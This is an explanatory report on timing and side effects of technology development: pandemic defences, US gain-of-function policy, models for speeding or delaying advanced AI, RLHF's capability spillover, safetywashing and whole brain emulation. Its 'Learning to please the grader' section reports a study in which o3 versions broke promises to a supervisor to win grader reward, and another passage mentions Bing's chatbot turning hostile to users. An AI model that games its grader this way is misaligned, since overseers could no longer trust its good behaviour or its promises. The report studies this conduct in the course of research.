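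Changes to buildings can also make infection less likely. Ventilation and filters remove airborne viruses, and germicidal far-ultraviolet lamps inactivate them using wavelengths that barely penetrate skin. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others. Preventing 60% of infections would reduce that number to 1, and the outbreak would stop growing. But if half of all infections happen at home and the other half in public buildings, lamps that prevented 80% of infections in public buildings would prevent only 40% overall. Each person would still infect 1.5 others. The outbreak would grow more slowly, which would give people more time to respond, but they would need masks or some other measure to end it.

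None of these measures guarantees protection. A warning helps only if officials believe it, so GCSP wants expert responders who can assess a threat and press for action. The lamps would have to be installed in many buildings before a pandemic, when owners have little reason to pay for them. But an attacker gains almost nothing from these measures, so uncertainty about how well they work mainly matters for judging whether they are worth the money.

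### Current US rules

On 20 July 2026 the United States government issued a policy that ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research (United States Government, 2026). The ban covers seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it evade a vaccine or recreating an extinct pathogen, if the result could seriously harm society. The possible harms expressly include information hazards. A new independent board will review projects that might fall under the ban, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy replaces the 2024 rules.

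The ban targets research that changes a pathogen, so collecting wild viruses and studying them unaltered seems to fall largely outside it. Purely computational work is generally outside it too. Fieldwork abroad has to meet American oversight standards, and the US will no longer fund such work in countries it lists as a concern. A new program like PREDICT would therefore be harder to run, but not clearly illegal.

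The American Society for Microbiology says the broad categories will hinder the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight and thinks the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. It also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Agencies had until mid-November to issue detailed guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review bodies.

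A single board is one way to counter the unilateralist's curse, but only among scientists who need its approval. Extending the ban to private funding would take an act of Congress. The rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA have the same gap. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that a new policy on screening orders covers only federally funded science.

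### The seven questions for both approaches

| Question | Finding and ranking animal viruses | Monitoring wastewater for any pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The US was the largest funder, so its money probably brought findings forward by years | Testing for known viruses already exists, so new money mainly adds the search for unknown ones |
| Benefit | Helps if the next pandemic virus is on the list and someone acts on it | Can detect natural and engineered viruses, if infected people shed enough |
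| Partial success | A ranking without vaccines brings most of the danger and little of the benefit | Each city that joins makes early detection likelier |
| Hostile use or abuse | An attacker can choose any virus on the list | Of little use to attackers, but could reveal private facts about a neighbourhood |
| Spillover and timing | Findings may help someone engineer a worse virus | Better sequencing speeds up biology in general |
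| Behavioural response | Other countries may start their own searches | Officials may start to ignore alarms after several false ones |
| Reversibility | Nobody can withdraw a published ranking | A city can stop sampling |

It also matters whether the ranking or the defences come first. Esvelt accepts that restraint may not last forever and wants to use the time to build other defences. A ranking published after cities had monitoring, protective equipment and cleaner air would help an attacker less than the same ranking published today. It would also help everyone else less, because those defences would already protect people against many of the viruses on it.

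## Bringing advanced AI forward to reduce other dangers

Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, could in principle prevent wars, design defences against new diseases and give governments better advice. Nick Bostrom argued in his 2002 paper on human extinction that it would therefore be good to get it early. He knew it had dangers of its own, but thought humanity would have to face those at some point anyway. He mainly compared it with nanotechnology, arguing that a superintelligence could shorten the time between the first dangerous self-replicating machines and an adequate defence against them, whereas having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

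This argument works if superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If people can use the extra years to make it safer, hurrying it adds some risk. When someone wants to hurry AI itself, the formula simplifies to *c* − *x* for each year of haste, where *c* is the risk added by losing a year of preparation and *x* is the other risk avoided. Most of the debate is about the sizes of *c* and *x*.

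### Bostrom on faster hardware

Bostrom was more cautious by 2014. In *Superintelligence* he asked whether faster progress in computer hardware would be good, and decided that it would probably be bad for humanity's long-term prospects. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives his reasons:

- AI would arrive sooner, so people would have less time to prepare.
- Developers with more computing power can use brute force, so they need less understanding of what they are building.
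- By the time someone finds the right software, there may already be enough computers to run it on a huge scale. This "hardware overhang" would make the transition faster and leave less time to respond.
- Cheap hardware helps small projects compete, and Bostrom expected them to care less about safety.

Developments since then have supported the worry about brute force. The computing power that developers use to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, and researchers are still trying to understand what happens inside those models.

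The guide also reports Kenzi Amodei's objection that Bostrom may underestimate the danger of waiting. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation that has spread between them, so something must prevent such civilisations from arising around nearly all stars. A rogue superintelligence that colonised space would be just as visible as its makers. If the obstacle lies ahead of us, it is therefore probably something other than AI that comes before advanced AI. But the obstacle may equally lie behind us, for example in the origin of life. One participant in the reading group replied that the known risks don't look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, which seems right.

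The same chapter of *Superintelligence* warns about "second-guessing", the habit of justifying a harm by the reaction it is expected to provoke. For example, someone might argue that people should start building AI at once because it is so dangerous. They would reason that society will prepare only once it takes the danger seriously, which will happen only once a large effort to build AI is under way. Someone might similarly welcome a medium-sized disaster because it would teach people to take precautions. Bostrom doubted that anyone could steer public debate so precisely, and he thought the practice would make it harder for people to trust what others say.

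### The 2015 model

In 2015 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, tried to quantify both the risk from advanced AI and the other risks it might reduce, in the GiveWell blog post *Differential technological development*. It used a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, of which 5 percentage points came from advanced AI.

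That leaves 14 percentage points for all other risks. The model spreads this risk evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100 and assumes that safe AI would end it. Bringing AI forward by a year then removes 14 ÷ 85, or about 0.16 points, of other risk. If it also raises the risk from AI by 0.16 points, from 5% to 5.16%, the two effects cancel. So the change lowers total risk only if it raises AI risk by less than 3.3% in relative terms.

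The model doesn't specify how much AI risk would rise, but the post gives an example. If 20 more years of research would cut AI risk from 5% to 2.5%, each year AI is brought forward would add 0.125 percentage points of AI risk, less than the 0.16 points it would remove from other dangers. Hurrying AI would then make humanity slightly safer.

The answer is very sensitive to how AI compares with the other dangers:

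| AI risk compared with all other risk | Rise in AI risk that cancels a one-year speed-up |
|---|---|
| One tenth as large | 11.8% of its value |
| Three tenths as large | 3.9% |
| Equal | 1.2% |
| Three times as large | 0.4% |
| Ten times as large | 0.1% |

Suppose AI risk is 10% and all other risks add up to 1%. Bringing AI forward by a year then adds risk on net if it raises AI risk above about 10.01%.

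The post lists eight limitations, several of which could reverse the result. For example, if AI would arrive in 2050 and nanotechnology not until 2060, bringing AI forward to 2049 avoids none of the danger from nanotechnology. The risks from future technologies are also probably small now and larger later, so the next few years may carry much less risk than the average 0.16 points. And AI might not end every other danger, since nuclear weapons would still exist.

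Another limitation is that nobody knows whether early or late research on AI safety achieves more. The 5% also already depends on some guess about when AI will arrive and how much people will have prepared by then. Speed also affects who builds AI first and how peaceful the world is when they do. Open Philanthropy had little confidence in the survey because people who attend a conference on catastrophes are probably more worried than most.

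The 2008 answers are now mainly of historical interest. In 2020 Toby Ord put the existential risk from AI at 10% over the century. On his figures, other new technologies add 0.08 percentage points of risk a year, so bringing advanced AI forward by a year reduces total risk only if it raises AI risk by less than 0.8% of its value, that is, from 10% to less than 10.08%.

Some recent estimates of AI risk are far higher. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. Combined with Ord's 0.08 points, this lowers the limit to about 0.1%. The limit falls further, to about 0.03%, because AI would end the other dangers only in the 25% of cases in which people kept control of it.

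### What speeds up along with AI

McAleese discusses the best argument for hurrying AI. If AI comes first and goes well, humanity faces only the danger from AI, but if engineered viruses and nanotechnology come first, humanity has to survive those and then AI as well. He calls hurrying AI for this reason a reordering strategy, and he objects that it leaves less time to prepare for AI. Slowing the other dangerous technologies would produce the same order without losing that time, though he admits that coordinating this might be difficult.

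AI may also increase the other dangers before it can reduce them. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, expects advances in AI to lower the barriers to making biological weapons. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds autonomous drones and the threat of a major war to the list of dangers. He thinks that if death rates change sharply when AI is close to superintelligence, they are more likely to rise than to fall. Speeding up AI would then bring forward these dangers as well as the means to reduce them, so *x* would be smaller than the 2015 model suggests.

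Clancy's own model covers the case where faster science brings forward a danger but not the technology that would end it. He assumes that advances in biology will at some point let small groups make viruses worse than any in nature, and that this danger will last until something like transformative AI ends it. If the danger arrives a year earlier but AI does not, the world spends an extra year in danger. He weighs this added risk against the higher incomes and longer lives that science brings.

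If engineered viruses could kill many people but not end civilisation, faster science would be worth it as long as they raised everyone's yearly chance of dying by less than about 0.13 percentage points. Clancy took forecasts from a tournament that included biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting contests. The experts' answers imply an increase of about 0.04 percentage points and the superforecasters' about 0.002, both well below the 0.13 threshold.

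The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less clear. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk of 0.023%, more than 140 times the superforecasters' 0.00016%. On the experts' figures, slowing science is better if the long-run future is worth more than 100 to 500 years of the world as it is today. The threshold rises to roughly 20,000 to 100,000 such years on the superforecasters' figures.

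Clancy trusts the superforecasters more. He notes, for example, that forecasters who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to estimate a lower extinction risk. He puts the chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk at about 6%, but concedes that even a chance that small could decide the matter if enough is at stake.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider the effect of speeding up all technology together. In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. Suppose the risk is 0.2% a year for the next 50 years of progress at the current pace, then falls almost to zero, for a total risk of about 10%. If all progress happens twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 25 years and the total risk is about 5%. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain eventually, so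 speeding up can't make it more likely. Stopping progress permanently would also make catastrophe certain eventually, because the yearly risk would stay at its current level.

They also argue that the yearly risk is likely to fall eventually, because richer societies give up more consumption for safety. A newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This assumes a government that responds sensibly as it grows richer, and AI companies may not behave like that. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a market in which, above a certain size, companies race to build human-level AI even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

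The result also requires safety to speed up as much as danger does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a second model, in which protective measures reduce the yearly risk in proportion to 1/(1 + *t*)², where *t* is time, however fast technology advances. If the danger from technology grows like (1 + *t*)^0.5, the yearly risk falls fast enough that humanity may survive for ever. If speeding up technology makes the danger grow like (1 + *t*)^1.5 instead, the yearly risk falls too slowly and a catastrophe is certain.

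Hurrying AI alone looks more like the second model than the first, since faster AI progress doesn't make treaties and regulators faster. Safety research might speed up if AI does much of it. The danger from AI is also largely a step risk, and the simplest result doesn't apply to step risks. If building superintelligence is a single gamble with fixed odds, building it earlier doesn't change the risk from that gamble.

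### How long to wait

Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, offers a rule for when to launch AGI. Suppose another year's work would raise the chance of a safe transition from 90% to 90.9%, a proportional gain of 1%. Waiting that year lowers total risk if the chance of some other catastrophe in the meantime is below 1%. The best time to launch is when the proportional gain from waiting equals the chance of another catastrophe.

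Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish developers should accept even more risk, so they may respond to safer AI by launching systems they would otherwise have held back. For example, sharing safety techniques might persuade a company that would have refused to launch at a 50% risk to go ahead at 20%.

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom returns to the question of timing, but unlike in his earlier work, he considers only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, he estimates, they might live about 1,400 years. If it were launched at once with a chance *x* of killing everyone, they would have an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years left, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97%.

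Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, but the patient in that comparison consents. The calculation would also justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, since the average is 42 years, and hardly anyone would accept that.

The table below compares his aim with the aim of minimising existential risk. It uses the basic formula in his appendix and Binder's rule, and assumes that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. It sets other existential risks at Ord's 0.08% a year.

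| AI risk if launched now | Best wait for the lifespans of people alive today | Best wait for the lowest existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 25 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 31 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 40 years |

The waits differ because a year of delay does more harm by one measure than by the other. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die in each year of delay, whereas the yearly chance of losing humanity's whole future is only 0.08%. So two people who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree by decades about when to launch it.

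In Bostrom's more detailed models, some periods of waiting are more useful than others. Safety work may go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to be dangerous, because they can test that system and use it to help with the research. He therefore often recommends moving quickly until that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This could also suit someone who cares only about existential risk, provided the pause happens. A company that hurries may find a rival close behind and have no time to pause.

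He also lists ways in which a pause could backfire:

- It might come too early, find nothing to fix and discredit later pauses.
- An exemption for national security might push the work into military programmes.
- Hardware might go on improving, so that progress is explosive when the pause ends.
- The system that enforces the pause might become a tool of oppression, or the pause might become permanent.

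### Delaying one project

Gan estimates that a well-used delay might cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8% in one scenario, while customers would lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. At full speed, the scenario's leading laboratory would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at practically everything. With the delay, it first spends its computing power on safety research, then follows the same development schedule up to a year late. Its computing power quadruples every year, so after a year's wait it can keep to that schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research.

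A reduction of 67 points is more than 800 times the 0.08 points of other risk that a year's delay would add. Even if Gan's figure were a hundred times too high, the delay would still reduce total risk. But the figure depends on judgements by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. If research achieved nothing, a delay would only leave people exposed for longer to the AI systems that already exist. Gan also does not model the rival beyond assuming that it would need about a year to catch up.

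Delaying one project may hardly delay the technology. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.) In December, the AI Futures Project modelled the effect and estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later. Anthropic was continuing its smaller-scale research, and its decision did not bind its competitors.

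The technology's delay is therefore about 6% of the project's delay. If each year of preparation lowers AI risk by 1 point, as McAleese guessed, two to three days lower it by about 0.007 points. Anthropic's decision could still reduce risk by more than that if the extra work makes its model safer or harder to steal. The decision could also encourage others to do the same. Bostrom thinks a pause by the frontrunner is relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He suggests a competitor might agree to stop too if the case for caution were strong enough.

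The same calculation applies to a company that wants to hurry. If it finishes a model six weeks early while its rivals are close behind, the world may get the benefits of advanced AI only a few days sooner. In that case, the company has spared humanity only a few days of exposure to war and disease, not six weeks.

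## Alignment research that also makes AI more capable

More time before advanced AI arrives would allow more alignment research, but some of that research also makes AI more useful and so shortens that time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known example. Safety researchers developed it to make AI do what people want, and it helped turn language models into popular products.

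### How human feedback works

A newly pretrained language model simply continues whatever text it receives. If someone asks it a question, it may reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers usually correct this in three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to each request, and people choose the ones they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called the reward model, to score answers.
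3. The language model practises on many more requests, and the training reinforces whatever earns high scores.

If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the reward model's predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and two points means 88%. In the third step, developers subtract a penalty when the language model's behaviour differs greatly from its earlier behaviour. Without the penalty, the language model might learn to produce strange answers that the reward model overrates.

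Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) appealed to safety researchers because people can often recognise good behaviour that they can't define. A good backflip, for example, is hard to specify with a formula, but in 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do one using about 900 human judgements. Paul Christiano (2023), who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, recalls in a post on the forum LessWrong that many colleagues in the field had expected human judgements to cost too much. He wanted to get the basic method working before moving on to supervising AI whose work people can't easily check.

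The commercial value of RLHF became clear in 2022. OpenAI used human feedback to train a model called InstructGPT. In its tests, people preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to the ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion, more than 100 times as many. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it also trained with RLHF. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer app up to then.

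### Did it do more harm than good?

Christiano thinks research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) sped up AI only slightly. He argues that companies could have got most of the commercial benefit by training models to imitate good answers, and would have adopted RLHF themselves once it was profitable enough. He guesses that his own work at OpenAI, including some on early language models, brought powerful AI forward by days. The research also taught people how to train models on human judgements, a skill needed for more ambitious methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner. Researchers could also study realistic cases of models misleading the people who judge them.

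In the comments on Christiano's post, one critic attributes most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. He blames ChatGPT for about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and for a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replies that ChatGPT became popular mainly because anyone could easily talk to it and few people had noticed how good language models had become.

Christiano and his critic both cite thin evidence. Christiano points to two OpenAI models from 2022, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other trained with RLHF, and says the second was only modestly better. But the two may have differed in other ways. The critic points to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was often hostile to users in early 2023. He thinks Microsoft built it without RLHF, but this was an outsider's guess, and Microsoft may instead have trained it badly.

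Christiano and the critic came closer to agreeing when they estimated the speed-up. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be 2 to 5%. Christiano found that plausible, and guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the extra money would go disproportionately to companies trying to build the most advanced AI. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which gives a speed-up of four to eight weeks from RLHF. If each lost year of preparation adds 1 percentage point of risk, as McAleese guessed, RLHF added 0.08 to 0.15 points on the critic's figures. Christiano's estimate for his own work gives around 0.01 points.

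Much of the remaining disagreement is about what would have happened without Christiano's work. Another commenter argues that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, his work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm. Christiano answers that nearly all science makes things happen sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is right, but it limits the credit for RLHF as well as the blame. If companies would have had the method a few years later, the only benefit of the early research was what people learned in those years.

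Safety researchers may not have learned much from working on RLHF. Christiano concedes that most of the techniques he hoped to build on it didn't work well with models as small as GPT-3 and needed models roughly a hundred times larger than he had expected. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on something else and let companies develop RLHF. This seems a more serious problem for his defence than the dispute over investment.

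### Measuring spillover

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, propose that researchers measure a new method's effect on both safety and general ability. Suppose two methods each raise a model's score on a safety test from 60 to 70. If the first leaves the model's general ability unchanged and the second also makes it better at mathematics and programming, the first is more clearly an improvement in safety. They call the second method's side effect a capabilities externality. They argue that training on human feedback tends to have one because users prefer smarter models.

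Some safety research does little or nothing to make AI more capable. Anomaly detection, for example, identifies inputs that are unlike anything in a model's training data. More accurate image models tend to be better at this, but some methods improve it with hardly any change in accuracy.

This comparison leaves out what would have happened without the research. Even a large gain in general ability does little harm if other companies were about to make it anyway.

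Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They collected 26 chat models' scores on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, then calculated a single capability score for each model, using the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This score captured 71% of the variation in the test scores. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means identical rankings, and −100% means reversed rankings. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour.

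| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Calibration error | Knowing how likely its answers are to be right | 20% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get round its safeguards | −31% |
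| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark that has an 80% correlation with capability is in effect another capability test. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability. A company can do well on these just by building a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

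For a funder, a high correlation between truthfulness and capability is mainly a reason to suspect that research on truthfulness would change little, because bigger models may become more truthful without it. But the correlation doesn't measure how much a piece of research speeds up AI. A new technique could make a particular model more truthful without making it more capable, even though the two qualities rise together across 26 models. Finding out requires testing the same model with and without the technique, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend.

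Ren and colleagues also conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research. Their correlations don't establish this, partly because their study left out areas without well-established benchmarks, such as understanding what happens inside a model. The models they tested are also old now, and the correlations may have changed.

### Learning to please the grader

Safety scores can also mislead if a model behaves well only because it expects good behaviour to earn a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning encourages this, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in training, before any safety training. Automated graders score the model's work in this kind of reinforcement learning, so the results concern a method closely related to RLHF rather than RLHF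 itself.

A model that pursues high scores and a model that shares its developers' aims behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers trained copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. Some copies got documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. Other copies got documents that swapped these preferences. Each copy was then given a task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it.

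| Version of o3 | Broke promise if grader rewards finishing | Broke promise if grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The version from late in training mostly did what it believed the grader wanted. This tendency also grew during training when the choice was only about programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, though the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks. When the documents described a disagreement that didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and OpenAI's leaders, the models' behaviour changed much less during training.

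The released o3 had safety training, so it may behave differently. But more training of the same kind may not remove the tendency, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets full marks. If RLHF has a similar effect, it reduces risk less than the good behaviour of today's chatbots suggests.

### Byrnes's test

Some alignment research is hard to separate from progress in AI because developers need the same knowledge. In *“Endgame Safety” for AGI*, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines knowing a secret, X, that would help others find a safety idea, Y, but that developers also need to build AGI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can.) Publishing X would let work on Y begin. Byrnes would keep X secret, because somebody will discover it before AGI anyway, and people can work on Y then. Until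 then, they can do safety research that doesn't need X. He compares hurrying to the final stage before AGI with making every safety researcher hibernate for several years.

Suppose X would otherwise come out in 2030 and AGI in 2035. If publishing X in 2028 moves AGI to 2033, people still have five years to work on Y, which depends on X, but they have lost two years for everything else. Byrnes has this case in mind. But if AGI also has to wait for better chips, publishing X might bring it forward by only three months. People would then have nearly two more years for Y and only three months less for other work.

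RLHF looks more like the second case. Companies would probably have needed something like it anyway, and even by the critic's figures, it advanced AI by only weeks. The early start could have been worth the acceleration if the follow-up research had not had to wait for larger models.

Byrnes's advice also assumes there is enough useful work to do without X. One commenter on his post, who mostly agrees with him, says that if machine learning had stopped for fifty years starting in 2007, safety researchers would eventually have run out of things to discover, but thinks the field is still very far from that point. Christiano, by contrast, expects most of the valuable safety work to happen once researchers can study systems that are nearly dangerous. The experiments on o3 give his view some support, since they required a model with a concept of a grader.

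A more pessimistic reply is that safety research may be harmless only because it avoids the question of how intelligence works, and may fail for the same reason. Byrnes studies what goals to give an AI that learns by reinforcement. He thinks developers can build such an AI while mostly ignoring this question, so answering it shouldn't speed them up much. It is much less clear whether the answer would be enough to keep the AI safe.

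Byrnes accepts that some safety work has to wait until the final stage, but thinks leaving most of it until then would be reckless. Developers will be racing one another, and hiring ten times as many people won't make a new idea mature ten times faster. Even if researchers can reproduce a failure, they may find that they can fix it only by starting again with a different design, which they no longer have time to do.

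### When safer AI makes developers bolder

Safety research can also add risk without helping anyone build more capable AI because, as Binder warned, developers may respond to safer AI by taking more risk.

*Notes on risk compensation* shows how this can happen with a single developer. Suppose *S* is the amount of safety research and the developer chooses how capable to make its AI, *C*. Everyone survives with probability e^(−*C*/*S*), and the developer values survival at 1 + *C*. Its best choice is then *C* = *S* − 1, or no AI if *S* is below 1. The last column of the table shows the results for a developer that has no use for capability above 1.

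| Safety research (*S*) | Capability chosen (*C*) | Chance of survival | Chance if *C* can't exceed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 90% |

The first advances in safety make AI worth building, which lowers humanity's chance of survival. Later advances raise it again, but only if the developer has a reason to stop adding capability. For example, if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Once flying was common, further safety improvements mostly saved lives, because passengers gain little from a more reckless flight.

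In a model by Robert Trager and his colleagues, described in Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, each company chooses between safety and performance, and better performance helps it beat its rivals. A safety breakthrough lets every company take more risk to improve performance, which can cancel the breakthrough's whole benefit. Careless companies add less risk because they are already near the highest performance they can afford. A small breakthrough may therefore reduce risk more among careless companies than among moderately careful ones.

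In this model, total risk rises only if the breakthrough makes AI safer at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this combination highly unlikely in practice.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about races between two countries, finds that making a technology safer can raise risk if the countries are not yet using its most dangerous version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious version has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and a more powerful version has a 20% chance, which research then cuts to 8%. A country already using the powerful version is now safer, but one using the cautious version may decide that 8% is acceptable and switch, which raises the risk from 2% to 8%. If the research had cut the powerful version's risk to 1%, both countries would be safer.

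Bitter enemies are more likely to be using the powerful version already, so safety research is more likely to help them. Countries on better terms need a larger improvement before total risk falls. Hostility still makes things worse overall, because it drives countries to take the risk in the first place. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises a related model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in which two companies may race indefinitely only if the risk of disaster is low.

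AI developers might move faster if alignment looked easier, which would offset some of the safety benefit of alignment research. How much this matters depends on whether fear of a disaster is holding them back. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model suggests that it restrains at least one company, so a partial loss of the benefit is plausible. An overall increase in risk would require more special conditions, and is least likely after a breakthrough that removes most of the danger.

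Developers may also ignore the research. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that financial incentives may lead reckless companies to reject even convincing safety work, while cautious companies may lose revenue by turning down contracts on safety grounds. RLHF largely avoided this problem because it made products better, so even companies that didn't care about safety had a reason to use it.

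## Whole brain emulation

Some people hope to avoid the hardest parts of alignment by copying a mind that already has human values. In whole brain emulation, researchers would scan a person's brain in great detail and run a working copy of it on a computer. The copy should remember, reason and care about things much as the person did. Supporters think such copies could do the work of advanced AI more safely, or at least help supervise AI systems. Nobody is close to emulating a human brain, so a funder today can only decide whether to back research that might make emulation possible.

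### What an emulation requires

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

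Building an emulation takes three kinds of work:

1. Researchers record when neurons fire in a living brain, using electrodes or proteins that make active cells glow under a microscope.
2. They map the wiring of a dead brain. This usually means cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick, imaging each slice and tracing every neuron and synapse (a junction between neurons) from one image to the next. The finished map is a connectome.
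3. They write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, and adjust the numbers until the model neurons behave like the recorded ones. A full model also needs rules for how the neurons and synapses change over hours and days, because those changes are how a brain learns.

The rules for how a brain changes are the least understood part of an emulation. Most existing models leave them out, according to the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* A model without them might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it can't form a lasting memory. Antidepressants and sleep loss change people's moods and memories through small changes in brain chemistry, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules might gradually turn into a different person. That would undermine the main reason for expecting it to be safe.

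### How far the research has got

Nobody has recorded the activity of nearly all the neurons in any animal at once. The closest attempts cover about half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish, according to the overview *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. The worm has only about 300 neurons, but its head swings as it crawls, and current software can't track the moving cells.

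Mapping is further along. In September 2026, after a decade of work, Google and the Janelia research campus released a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | 300 | Complete, in about ten individuals |
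| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, with people still correcting the map |
| Fruit fly | 166,000, with nerve cord | Complete, in both sexes |
| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain |

The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 for small animals today. According to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, it would have to fall another ten-thousandfold, to about one cent per neuron, for a human map to cost around a billion dollars. Much of the expense comes from correcting software's mistakes in tracing neurons, and newer software has greatly reduced that work.

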